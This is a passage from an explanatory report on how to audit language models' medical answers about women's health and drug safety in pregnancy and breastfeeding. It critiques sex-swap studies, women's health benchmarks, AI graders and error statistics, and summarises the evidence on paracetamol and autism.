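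All the studies that swapped patients' sex tried to exclude cases specific to one sex. Gourabathina and colleagues removed cancers such as ovarian and prostate, Rickman dropped records that mentioned sex-specific body parts, and Young and Matthews excluded obstetric patients, then left 22 sex-linked cases unpaired. These exclusions make a changed answer easier to interpret, but they remove many of the cases where a model needs to know something specific about women. The studies can therefore show that a model treats women differently without good reason, but not that it fails to treat them differently when it should.

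The exclusions may be incomplete, because Young and Matthews kept other patients with abdominal pain, and a possible pregnancy could justify some of the changed ratings for younger women. Gemini's tilt against women was absent between ages 18 and 44 and strongest over 65, which would fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

An auditor can include pairs whose answers should differ by sex and pairs whose answers should match, and count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that always gives both sexes the same answer will then fail the first kind, and a model that changes its answer needlessly will fail the second. If studies haven't settled whether women need a different answer, giving them the same advice as men with a caveat about the evidence should pass, as it would for the 80-year-old on orforglipron.

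Doctors can help check whether an edit has accidentally changed the case. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three doctors read each version of a case, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then kept only the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same after a change of gender or tone. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average after the change, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2 points.

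The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but that was almost guaranteed because the researchers had selected cases on which it stayed about the same. The fall in the models' accuracy is still informative. Random variation would correct about as many answers as it made wrong, so it would not normally cause a drop of 14 points.

Doctors' agreement can't establish the right answers for every pair, however. Studies of emergency care have found that women with heart problems wait longer and get less thorough tests than comparable men. If doctors and a model share that bias, comparing the model with doctors will make its answers look justified. Where a guideline or a trial gives separate results for women, the auditor should base the answer key on those results and consult doctors only about the remaining pairs.

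### Errors that can spoil the comparison

The most damaging mistake is to choose questions because a model failed them. Suppose an auditor picks questions at random for three cells, but fills the cell for women and thin evidence with questions from bad model answers that doctors have posted online. The error rate in that cell will be high whatever the true pattern is. Part of the excess will disappear if the auditor asks the same questions again, because some of the original failures happened by chance.

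Keeping only questions that an older model got wrong hides differences in that model's error rate, even if the same filter is applied to every cell. Its error rate on the 800 selected questions is 100% in every cell, so the measured degradation is zero. The auditor can instead compare the error rates before filtering, using the number of questions tried in each cell to find 200 failures. If it took 800 questions for women with thin evidence and 1,400 for women with strong evidence, the original error rates were 25% and 14%.

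Another common mistake is to treat several questions about one disease as independent. A model that knows little about Barth syndrome will probably get all the questions about it wrong. If a cell has five questions on each of 40 diseases, and the correlation between answers on the same disease is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. The 200 questions provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. If this applies to all four cells, the interval in the example widens from 10 points on either side to about 15. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered data. An auditor can also estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole diseases instead of single questions.

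Repeating questions doesn't solve this either. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* ran the notes of 50 patients through GPT-4o 100 times for each sex and collected 10,000 answers. That many repeats shows precisely how GPT-4o handles those 50 patients, but the sample is still only 50 patients. Similarly, the 1.7 million recommendations in the emergency department study came from 1,000 cases.

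These mistakes seem to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. If that were true of the invented audit, its interval would extend between 17 and 26 points on either side.

Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 subgroup comparisons where no real difference exists has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% threshold, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to 0.25%. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% would then take about 1,300 questions per group instead of 680. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which Rickman used, is less strict because it limits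 the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences instead of trying to prevent every one.

Either correction has to cover every comparison the auditor ran, including any left out of the published report. Naming a few subgroups in advance also helps. Young and Matthews predicted that gender differences would be largest for chest pain and psychiatric cases. For chest pain, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in only 10. This result is convincing partly because they had predicted it. Their prediction about psychiatric cases failed. They had not predicted the pattern by age, so another study should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

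Finally, many auditors use an AI model to grade the answers, and if its grades differ from clinicians' grades more often in one cell than another, this can create a false gap in error rates. Suppose the tested model gets 15% of answers wrong in both cells. The grader misses 10% of the wrong answers in each cell, and it marks 5% of correct answers wrong where the evidence is strong and 15% where it is thin, perhaps because it marks proper caution as evasion. The measured error rate will be about 18% where the evidence is strong and 26% where it is thin.

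To correct for this, clinicians can regrade a random sample from each cell without knowing the grader's verdict. If *f* is the share of correct answers that the grader wrongly rejects and *m* is the share of wrong answers that it misses, then:

true error rate = (measured error rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

For the cell with thin evidence, this gives (0.2625 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15 − 0.10), or 15%. The correction depends on the quality of the clinicians' sample, and the final interval has to include the uncertainty in *f* and *m*. If two clinicians often disagree about the same answer, the auditor should clarify the answer key before attributing errors to the grader.

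The patient's sex may also affect the grades an answer receives. Before Rickman compared any summaries, he ran three automatic scorers of emotional tone on male and female versions of the original records, which were otherwise identical. One scorer rated the two versions differently, so he dropped it. An auditor using an AI grader for paired cases can run the same test by checking that it gives the same grade to answers that differ only in the patient's sex.

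## Testing models on women's health

Published tests of models on women's health give very different results. In *Artificial intelligence in obstetrics and gynecology*, every answer that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gave on ten topics was acceptable. In a benchmark released in December 2025, 13 models failed about 60% of the questions. Much of this gap is probably because the first test covered common topics and accepted any answer that was adequately complete and "more correct than incorrect", while the second consisted entirely of questions that a model had already failed.

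### The Women's Health Benchmark

The second test comes from *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025). Seventeen recruited experts, mostly physicians, pharmacists and researchers, wrote 345 questions over six weeks about situations where women's symptoms or care may differ from men's. Each question went to one of 13 models, chosen at random, and the expert judged the answer without knowing which model had written it. An expert who rejected an answer had to explain the error and, where possible, cite a source.

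The researchers kept 96 questions that had produced a wrong answer and put them to all 13 models, which failed about 60% of the time. Failure rates ranged from 47% for GPT-5 to 73% for the small model Ministral-8B.

The 60% is not the error rate on women's health questions in general, as Cecula points out in *Are we evaluating LLMs properly, especially for women’s health?*, because the easier questions had mostly dropped out.

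The first-pass failure rate of 27.8% (96 of 345) is a better guide. Because the models were assigned at random, it estimates how often an average model among the 13 fails these questions. At that rate, we would expect an average model to fail 96 of the 345 questions. About 57 of those failures would be on the 96 benchmark questions, leaving 39 on the other 249, a failure rate of only about 16% on the questions that the benchmark left out.

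The 27.8% failure rate depends on how rejected cases are counted. The experts had submitted 143 failures, which is 41% of 345 if they all came from the same set of questions. An internal review cut these to 96 by removing duplicates, questions that were not specific to women, and cases where the expert had not identified a factual error or where the error mattered little. The published figures count all 47 removed cases as correct answers. Excluding them gives 96 of 298, or 32%. None of these figures measures how often models fail in everyday use, because experts looking for a model's flaws may write harder questions than patients do.

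One person with a PhD in clinical sciences graded all 1,248 answers in the second round, and could reject an answer only if it repeated the original error. An answer that avoided that error but recommended a dangerous dose would have passed. This rule lowers the failure rate and the choice of questions raises it, but the published data don't show the size of either effect.

The benchmark's own example has little to do with thin evidence, since it is well established that pregnant patients should avoid ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug. A clinician asks which one to give a patient with sudden fluid on the lungs. The question never says that she is pregnant, but mentions "two heart tones" on Doppler as a clue. The model listed pregnancy among the reasons to avoid the drug, but missed the clue and recommended a drug and a dose. The clue is arguably poor, since a single healthy heart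 also makes two sounds.

### WHBench

Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) wrote 47 scenarios for *WHBench*, a second benchmark with almost the same name. The scenarios cover ten topics, from fertility to bone health, and clinicians supplied reference answers. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose particular kinds of mistake, but did not select them based on whether models failed them. In March 2026 they put each scenario to 22 models three times, and an AI grader scored the answers on 23 criteria.

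Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 22 models, at 72.1%, and the grader judged 35.5% of its answers fully correct. The share of potentially harmful answers ranged from 12.8% to 90.8% across the models. Some of the models were old, such as GPT-4o, which scored 44.6%, compared with 66.8% for GPT-5.4.

These scores partly reflect what the researchers wanted in an answer. One criterion is that the answer considers social circumstances, such as whether the patient can get to a clinic. No model met it in more than 19.1% of its answers. A doctor might reasonably leave these circumstances out of a reply about diagnostic thresholds, and a low score on this criterion doesn't show whether the medical facts were right.

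The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. Models had no access to search. They were told to act as a specialist in women's health, cite guidelines, state how certain they were, mention recent changes and not ask clarifying questions. A patient who types a question into a chatbot gives no such instructions, but can answer a follow-up question.

### Two AI graders that often disagreed

To check the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers compared its grades with those of GPT-5.4. The two agreed on whether an answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect only 51.6% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

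kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published kappa of 0.238 implies that the graders would have agreed on about 36% of answers by chance alone. Their agreement beyond chance was less than a quarter of the maximum possible.

| What the graders judged | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall label | 51.6% | 0.238 | 36% |
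| Completeness | 75.1% | 0.501 | 50% |
| Following guidelines | 72.6% | 0.448 | 50% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 72.8% | 0.190 | 66% |
| Equity | 91.7% | 0.153 | 90% |

The row on uncertainty matters most for auditing models where evidence is thin. Graders agreed 72.8% of the time, but they would have agreed 66% of the time if they had given out the same mix of marks at random. The benchmark therefore can't reliably show which models express the right amount of doubt.

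The graders agreed much better on the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.916. Maurya and colleagues conclude that WHBench is well suited to comparing models, which seems fair for models that are far apart. But at that correlation, a typical model among the 22 can still move two or three places when the grader changes.

There is some doubt about first place because Anthropic made both the main grader and the top model, and AI graders can favour answers that resemble their own. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, so it is not a neutral check either. A grader from a company with no model in the ranking would be better, and having clinicians regrade a sample of answers would be better still.

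The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The 35.5% depends on the overall label, and the graders disagreed on that label nearly half the time, so a different grader might have produced a very different figure. The 3,100 scored answers add little reliability because they came from only 47 questions.

### Contraception, omissions and old guidance

Besides lacking a comparison group, neither benchmark rates the evidence behind its questions, so neither can link the models' mistakes to thin evidence.

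On WHBench, models scored lowest on contraception, one of the most heavily studied fields in medicine. This seems to count against the thin-evidence explanation. If errors depended only on the amount of research in a field, contraception should have been among the models' best topics.

But only five questions cover contraception, and they are not about typical users. One concerns a woman who takes carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that makes some hormonal contraceptives less effective. Others concern women who are breastfeeding, have just had a miscarriage or have survived breast cancer. Studies of healthy women on the pill don't settle what a breast cancer survivor should use, and few studies have looked directly at hormonal contraception in survivors. The interaction with carbamazepine, in contrast, is well documented. The researchers also rated the five questions slightly harder than the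 rest, giving each a difficulty of 4, while the other 42 averaged 3.5. The low score on contraception is therefore weak evidence against a link between thin human evidence and less reliable answers.

Many of the failures in both benchmarks are omissions or outdated guidance, which can occur even when the evidence is strong. In WHBench, 14 of the 47 questions test for missing information and six test for outdated guidelines. Two of those six are about thyroid hormone limits in early pregnancy, which the American Thyroid Association covered in guidelines issued in 2017.

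Of the 96 original errors in the Women's Health Benchmark, 16 are omissions and 13 are outdated guidance. The grader looked only for the original error, so the failure rates by type measure how often different models make the same mistake. Outdated guidance recurred in 69% of answers and omissions in 50%. This difference is consistent with models learning outdated answers from many of the same old web pages. But only 13 questions covered outdated guidance, so the 69% could be off by up to 25 points either way if the models tend to fail the same questions. Incorrect treatment advice, also covered by 13 questions, recurred even more often, at 76%.

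The Women's Health Benchmark sorts errors into eight types and WHBench targets ten, but neither has a category for answers that make a firm claim based on a few poor studies. WHBench does include some questions that could test for this, such as whether the supplement D-mannose prevents urinary infections and what metformin does for polycystic ovary syndrome. Its uncertainty criterion is the closest either benchmark comes to measuring overconfidence, but the two graders' scores on it barely agreed.

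### Menopause and a little-studied condition

Like the benchmarks, most studies of a single condition lack a comparison set of questions. *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* (Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer, 2026) tested three systems on ten invented cases, all about contraception. *Evaluating Accuracy and Readability of Responses to Midlife Health Questions* (Mondal, Tiu and colleagues, 2025) came closer by asking six chatbots 20 questions about midlife health in men and women, but it pooled the scores for both sexes.

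Other studies compare models with people. In *Assessing ChatGPT vs. evidence-based online responses for polycystic ovary syndrome self-management*, 43 health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers above evidence-based answers from the internet on 11 of 12 questions. This suggests that patients with the syndrome may lose little by asking a chatbot, though the professionals agreed poorly with one another. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people at turning endometriosis ultrasound reports into structured data. The best model averaged 86% accuracy, but the task tests how well a model reads a document rather than what it knows about the disease.

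Two studies that used almost the same method come closest to comparing strong and thin evidence. *Evaluation of the accuracy and readability of large language model responses* (2025) tested four AI tools on 35 questions about menopause and hormone therapy. *Performance of large language models as an information resource* (Safwan, Karam and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four on 26 questions about functional hypothalamic amenorrhoea, in which a woman's periods stop because of stress, undereating or too much exercise. There is far less research on this condition than on menopause. Several researchers worked on both studies, as the names on Karam, Shufelt and colleagues' *Reply* (2026) about the menopause study show.

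| Tool | Menopause, patients' questions | Amenorrhoea, patients' questions | Menopause, clinicians' questions | Amenorrhoea, clinicians' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 70% | 73% | 60% | 93% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 60% | 82% | 67% | 80% |
| Gemini | 30% | 73% | 47% | 80% |
| OpenEvidence | Not tested | Not tested | 60% | 100% |

Accuracy was higher for the little-studied condition in all seven comparisons, the opposite of what the thin-evidence explanation predicts. Each figure rests on between 11 and 20 questions, so some of the gaps could easily be due to chance. The gap for OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, is harder to attribute to chance. The tool answered 9 of 15 questions correctly on menopause and 15 of 15 on amenorrhoea, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time.

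A more serious problem with the comparison is that Safwan and colleagues counted an answer as accurate even if it was incomplete. If the menopause figures include only complete answers, the comparable figures for amenorrhoea fall to between 47% and 93%, and amenorrhoea scores higher in only five of the seven comparisons. The questions may also have differed in difficulty, because nobody matched them.

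If the difference is real, outdated text could explain it, because advice on hormone therapy has changed repeatedly since the early 2000s. The graders of the amenorrhoea answers relied largely on a single guideline from the Endocrine Society. Cecula, who works at the hormone-health company Dama Health, reports that clinicians complain that chatbots treat all hormone therapy as the same and rely on the Women's Health Initiative trial. Her report is anecdotal but consistent with the outdated-text explanation.

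The amenorrhoea study also contains an example of a borrowed figure. When asked how common the condition is, ChatGPT 3.5 and OpenEvidence answered that it accounts for 20–35% of cases in which a woman's established periods stop. Gemini's answer was that it affects approximately 30% of women of reproductive age, apparently applying a percentage of patients to all women. The same answer put the number of affected women in the US at 1.62 million, which would be 2–3% of women of that age. An auditor can catch this kind of mistake without knowing the true figure, because the two numbers are inconsistent.

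In the amenorrhoea study, answers to patient questions were most often wrong or incomplete on treatment decisions and long-term health. Safwan and colleagues suggest that limited evidence may be part of the reason. That is plausible, but treatment questions also require more judgement than definitions do, and 11 patient questions are too few to separate the two explanations. Both studies used models that are now far out of date.

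### Heart disease in women and men

Menopause has no male equivalent, so an audit has to compare a model's answers about it with its answers to a different set of questions. Researchers can use paired male and female cases for heart disease because it affects both sexes.

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger and colleagues gave GPT-4o male and female versions of 50 patients' notes and measured how high the true diagnosis ranked in the model's list of ten. The true diagnosis ranked significantly lower for the female version in eight cases and for the male version in three. The other 39 cases showed no significant difference.

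The title claims more than these results support. If GPT-4o favoured neither sex, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about 23% of the time. Several of the differences are also tiny. GPT-4o ranked coronary artery disease at an average position of 3.06 for the woman and 3.03 for the man. For one type of heart attack, the averages were 10.91 and 10.47 on a list of ten, so GPT-4o presumably missed it nearly every time in both sexes.

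The largest difference was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which had an average rank of 9.11 for the woman and 6.23 for the man. This difference might matter to a patient. The condition is several times more common in men, so a well-informed doctor would also rank it somewhat lower for a woman with the same symptoms, but the study provides no way to tell how much lower is justified.

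The researchers also report that GPT-4o misdiagnosed women with anxiety instead of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Anxiety or panic ranked higher on the woman's list, at an average position of 6.48 against 8.06. But atrial fibrillation averaged 1.25 on her list, so GPT-4o usually put the correct diagnosis first and anxiety well below it.

Another part of the study gives better evidence of biased text. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to invent 1,000 heart attack patients, 92.7% were men, compared with about 61% of real patients. It overrepresented men in 11 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions and women in the other four. If a model defaults to treating heart patients as men, a woman who doesn't mention her sex may get advice based on men. The study didn't test whether this happens, but an auditor could, by asking the same question with and without the patient's sex.

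Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, entered four invented cases into three online symptom checkers, each as a man and as a woman. The results differed by sex, but not always in the same direction. When the patient had chest pressure, Isabel Healthcare listed a heart attack first for the man and third for the woman. Without chest pressure, it listed a heart attack third for the man and first for the woman. The researchers entered each version only once, and always the man first, so some of the differences could be random.

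Docus AI, which uses a language model to write its explanations, rated an acute heart problem as highly likely in a man with jaw and back pain but no chest pain, and as moderately likely in a woman with the same symptoms. It justified the man's rating by stating that such symptoms occur "especially in males", but its explanation for the woman stated that they occur "especially in women". At least one of these statements must be wrong. The model seems to have changed a general claim about the evidence to match the patient's sex.

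A larger study, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, compared the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on male and female versions of radiology cases and found almost no difference. Of 36 comparisons with text-only models, two were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance. Both involved Gemini, which was more accurate on the male versions in one and on the female versions in the other. This is reasonable evidence that these models don't have a large general bias against women in radiology. It doesn't settle whether they do worse where evidence on women is thin, because the comparisons don't separate cases by the strength of the evidence behind them.

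### Finding a comparison set

The models released in late 2026 seem to have no published results on women's health. The latest version of WHBench appeared in November, but its tests date from March. *HerHealthEval* (2026), released in September, examines how well models understand women's health questions in different languages and styles, which is a separate problem from the evidence behind the answers.

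Some larger tests already cover many fields. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that models did better in common specialties, such as gastroenterology and emergency medicine, than in niche surgical ones, and suggests that the models had more text to learn from in the common specialties. That is plausible, but questions in niche specialties may also be harder.

An auditor could make a rough comparison using HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading rules written by doctors. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classified 97 of HealthBench's queries, or 2.6%, as reproductive and sexual health. That is twice as many questions as WHBench has, and the same models also answer thousands of other questions graded the same way. Developers who already run HealthBench could report scores for this group separately with almost no extra work.

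The auditor would still have to set aside the queries about men, rate the evidence behind the rest, and match them with questions of similar difficulty. The sample would also be small. If a model got 20% of the 97 wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The comparison could therefore reveal a large gap between women's health and other fields, but would probably miss a gap of 5 points.

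## Testing models on medicines in pregnancy and breastfeeding

Trials have left out nearly all pregnant women, so advice on medicines in pregnancy relies mostly on animal studies and on records of women who took a drug while pregnant. A model gives *false reassurance* when it claims a drug is safer than the evidence supports, which may lead a woman to keep taking something that harms the fetus. It raises a *false alarm* when it overstates the danger, which may lead her to stop a treatment she needs or end a pregnancy she wanted. Most published tests either count both errors together or mainly measure false reassurance.

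### What a complete answer contains

When human data are sparse, a complete answer describes the animal findings and the doses involved, how many exposed pregnancies researchers have followed, the background risk, the danger of leaving the illness untreated, and what is still unknown.

The more pregnancies a study includes, the smaller the increase in risk it can rule out. Suppose 3 of 100 babies exposed to a drug have a major birth defect, which is about the background rate. The 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the true risk could be almost three times the background rate. If 30 of 1,000 babies exposed to a second drug had one, the interval would be 2.0% to 4.3%. "Studies have found no increase" would be true of both drugs, but it should reassure a woman much more about the second.

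The background risk of birth defects gives a pregnant woman something to compare a drug's risk with. MotherToBaby, a North American service that answers questions about exposures in pregnancy, includes both risks in its fact sheet on the acne drug isotretinoin. About 3% of all babies have a birth defect, compared with 35% or more of those exposed to the drug.

Few drugs are as dangerous in pregnancy, but many exposed babies have no birth defect, so a reply that treats harm as certain is a false alarm even though the drug does cause birth defects. Han warns in *Usefulness and limitations of Chat GPT in getting information on teratogenic drugs* that misinformation about such notorious drugs could lead women to terminate pregnancies unnecessarily.

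A reply that leaves out the risks of the untreated illness makes every drug look worse, because the woman compares the drug with no risk. If she stops an epilepsy drug, for example, she may have a seizure. Models vary in how well they handle these risks. *Can large language models be trusted?* (2026) tested five models on depression during and after pregnancy. All five included a general disclaimer, but they differed markedly in how closely their answers followed established care. Copilot and Grok 4 gave the most comprehensive answers. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (2026), rheumatologists rated four models' answers about pregnancy and breastfeeding as similarly safe, but Grok's and Gemini's were less complete than ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's. Grok did well in one study and poorly in the other, so an auditor should test more than one illness.

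### Labels, teratology services and LactMed

Until 2015, US prescription labels summarised the risk in pregnancy with a letter: A, B, C, D or X. A drug could get a C because it had harmed animal fetuses or because nobody had studied it. Newer labels replace the letter with a written summary of the risk, advice for clinicians, and separate descriptions of the human and animal data. An answer key should follow the newer format so that it distinguishes evidence of harm from a lack of evidence.

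The auditor should read the whole label, because information about pregnancy usually has its own section, further down than "Contraindications". In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared the labels of 472 drugs with a medical database. They found only 2.6% of the database's contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take the drug) in the labels' "Contraindications" sections, and 22.9% in the whole labels.

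Teratology information services, which specialise in exposures that might harm a fetus, explain the evidence to patients and doctors and collect new cases. In a notice on its *Clopidogrel in pregnancy* page, the UK service (UKTIS) describes the pregnancy data on GLP-1 drugs, which include orforglipron and Ozempic, as limited. It asks women who conceived while taking one to record their pregnancies.

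LactMed, a free database from the US National Institutes of Health, covers breastfeeding. Its entries describe how much of a drug reaches the milk and the infant's blood, any effects in breastfed infants, effects on milk supply, and alternative drugs. Specialists often summarise the exposure as the *relative infant dose*:

relative infant dose = infant's daily dose from milk per kg / mother's daily dose per kg

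Suppose the milk contains 0.2 mg of a drug per litre and the infant drinks 0.15 litres per kg of body weight each day, so the infant receives 0.03 mg/kg a day. If the mother weighs 60 kg and takes 120 mg a day, her dose is 2 mg/kg and the relative infant dose is 1.5%. Specialists commonly treat anything below 10% as acceptable. This is a rule of thumb, and a small dose can still matter for a premature baby or a very potent drug.

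Questions about pregnancy and breastfeeding need separate answer keys. Women should generally avoid ibuprofen in the second half of pregnancy, but it is one of the preferred painkillers during breastfeeding because so little of it passes into the milk. A model that gives the same warning for both has raised a false alarm about breastfeeding.

### What the graded studies found

In *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5*, Cornelison, Axon and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot whether each of 87 common non-prescription drugs was safe in pregnancy and compared its answers with UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. Reviewers gave 70 answers full marks for safety, but eight of the 87 (9%) left out a situation in which women should avoid the drug.

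This study mostly measures false reassurance. Eleven answers scored 3 or less out of 5 for correctness, but only eight scored that low for safety, so at least three contained a significant error that the reviewers did not consider dangerous. Some of these may have been false alarms, but the paper does not describe them. The reviewers credited ChatGPT for useful extra information when it gave a "pregnancy risk category" for lansoprazole, a heartburn drug. If this was one of the old letter categories, the credit was for outdated information.

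*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Real-World Perinatal Medication Consultations* tested seven models newer than ChatGPT-3.5 on 64 questions drawn from the records of a Beijing maternity hospital. Senior clinical pharmacologists scored the 448 answers, and GPT-5.1 did best, averaging 9.1 out of 10. According to the study's supplement, *Composition of the perinatal medication consultation question set*, 25 questions were about safety in pregnancy or breastfeeding, and the rest covered dosing, side effects, interactions and complex treatment decisions.

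That average combines accuracy with relevance, usefulness and empathy. If the four count equally, an answer that scored 2 for accuracy and 10 for everything else would still get 8. The study's summary does not separate pregnancy from breastfeeding, or overly reassuring answers from overly alarming ones. *Benchmarking AI Chatbots for Maternal Lactation Support* (Özer Aslan and Aslan, 2025) tested three chatbots on breastfeeding alone, but its 20 questions were about milk supply, not medicines.

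*Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 drugs that a Korean safety database lists as contraindicated in pregnancy and 50 that it does not. Readers can work out both kinds of error from the results. The three unaided models got between 50% and 55% right, which looks like guessing.

The models were not guessing, however. The paper also gives each model's F1 score, which combines how many contraindicated drugs it flagged with how many of its warnings were correct:

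F1 = 2 × correct warnings / (2 × correct warnings + false alarms + missed risks)

Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. Both figures are possible only if it warned against all 100 drugs, which gives an F1 of 100/(100 + 50 + 0). The F1 scores can't be averages over both possible answers, although Bang and colleagues describe them that way, because such an average can never exceed the accuracy when the two groups of drugs are equal in size. The other counts for unaided models in the table come from the same calculation.

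| System | Missed risks, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 or 5 | 40 or 41 |
| GPT-4o mini with retrieval from the database | 5 | 1 |

Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 52% to 94%, although the paper's abstract gives the second figure as 87%. It also increased the number of missed risks from none to five. The database contained only contraindicated drugs, so when the search failed to find one, the system treated it as safe. The same would happen with a new drug that was not yet in the database.

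Which system is better depends on how harmful a missed risk is compared with a false alarm. If each missed risk counts as *w* false alarms, the unaided model's errors total 48 and those of the model with retrieval total 5*w* + 1, so retrieval is better unless *w* is above 9.4. Even then, a model that warns against nearly everything is useless for choosing between treatments, and women may learn to ignore its warnings.

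The Korean answer key also groups drugs known to cause harm with drugs that lack safety evidence. Of the 44 contraindicated drugs that the system identified with supporting evidence, 13 had only a vague reason, such as insufficient safety data in pregnant women. For these 13, saying that doctors advise against the drug because its risk is unknown would be a better answer than saying that it harms the fetus, but both answers count as correct.

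### Whether errors are more common for drugs with few recorded exposures

No published study seems to compare models' errors on drugs with many recorded pregnancies to their errors on drugs with few. The closest comparison is between medical fields. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could choose the safest of three drugs for an invented patient with a contraindication. Eight older models averaged 43.9% in obstetrics and gynaecology and 44.2% overall. Judging from the percentages, the obstetrics and gynaecology score is based on only about 67 questions, and the results don't separate pregnant patients from other women.

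Rayeed and colleagues give a reason to expect models to make errors about safety even for well-known drugs. For 574 drugs, Wikipedia and a sample of PubMed abstracts together mentioned 29% of the conditions each drug treats but only 16% of its contraindications. Drug labels mentioned the two about equally often. As the open model Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, its accuracy on what drugs treat rose from 32% to 50%, while its accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% (guessing would give 20%). These were small models, and the researchers did not examine pregnancy separately.

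Bang and colleagues' unaided models mostly raised false alarms, rather than giving the false reassurance we might expect from models with so little information about contraindications. The format of the questions may explain this. A model with no information about a drug can answer "no" to every question about pregnancy, but it has no equally cautious choice when given a list of diseases. When Rayeed and colleagues added the option "Not enough information to tell", two of their four models chose it for more than half of the contraindication questions.

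Cornelison and colleagues' results would be the easiest to reanalyse, because their appendix lists all 87 drugs. An auditor could ask them for the individual scores and, before looking at the scores, record how many first-trimester exposures the published studies of each drug include. The auditor could then compare the scores for drugs with, say, fewer than 200 exposures, 200 to 1,000, and more than 1,000.

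With only eight safety failures, a seven-to-one split between two equal halves of the drug list would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the auditor should use the full five-point scores. The comparison could also make a model look safer on little-studied drugs than it is, because the failures were omitted warnings and these drugs have fewer known warnings to omit. The study excluded any drug without pregnancy information in UpToDate, so the drugs with the least evidence are missing.

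Bang and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test. Someone could divide the 50 contraindicated drugs into those with evidence of harm in humans, those with evidence of harm only in animals, and those without adequate data, then count the missed risks in each group. They could also regrade the explanations to see whether the system claimed harm where the database records only a lack of data.

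### Paracetamol and autism

On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women around a dozen times not to take Tylenol, the US brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen), because of a possible link with autism. The announcement appeared to rely on existing studies rather than significant new research (Fortune, 2025). The FDA gave milder advice, recommending caution and using the drug only for fever, which doctors already routinely advised (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

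The evidence on whether paracetamol is linked to autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is extensive but observational. In August 2025, Ann Bauer and colleagues published a review of 46 studies. Many found no link, while some suggested that the drug might occasionally worsen other causes, such as genetic ones, according to *Trump Distorts Facts on Autism, Tylenol and Vaccines, Scientists Say* (Maxmen, 2025).

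The illness being treated or the genes that parents pass on could explain a link between paracetamol use in pregnancy and autism. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they share a mother and many of her genes and circumstances. A 2024 study of nearly 2.5 million Swedish children found that autism was about 5% more common among those whose mothers had used paracetamol in pregnancy. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings whose mother had used it in only one of the pregnancies.

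Critics of the Swedish study argue that it missed most of the women who took the drug. Its records showed use in only about 7.5% of pregnancies, while surveys elsewhere typically find that around half of pregnant women take paracetamol. Suppose the drug raised the rate of autism from 2.0% to 2.4%, a 20% increase. If half of the women recorded as non-users had taken it, the rate in that group would be 2.2% and the apparent increase only 9%. The problem can be worse in sibling comparisons, because many mothers behave the same way in each pregnancy, so a recorded difference between pregnancies is more often a recording error.

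The sibling results still make a large effect unlikely, though small effects are harder to exclude. No study has shown that paracetamol causes autism. OR Manager's *Global medical community rejects Trump’s Tylenol-autism claims* (2025) reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) called the announcement "irresponsible" and cited two decades of data showing no link. An answer key shouldn't say that the data show no link, because some studies did find an association. British and European regulators kept their advice that pregnant women can take paracetamol when they need it.

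The warning seems to have changed behaviour. The Public's Radio carried a report that pregnant women in emergency departments took less paracetamol after it. If some of them left a high fever untreated or took ibuprofen late in pregnancy instead, the warning may have caused harm.

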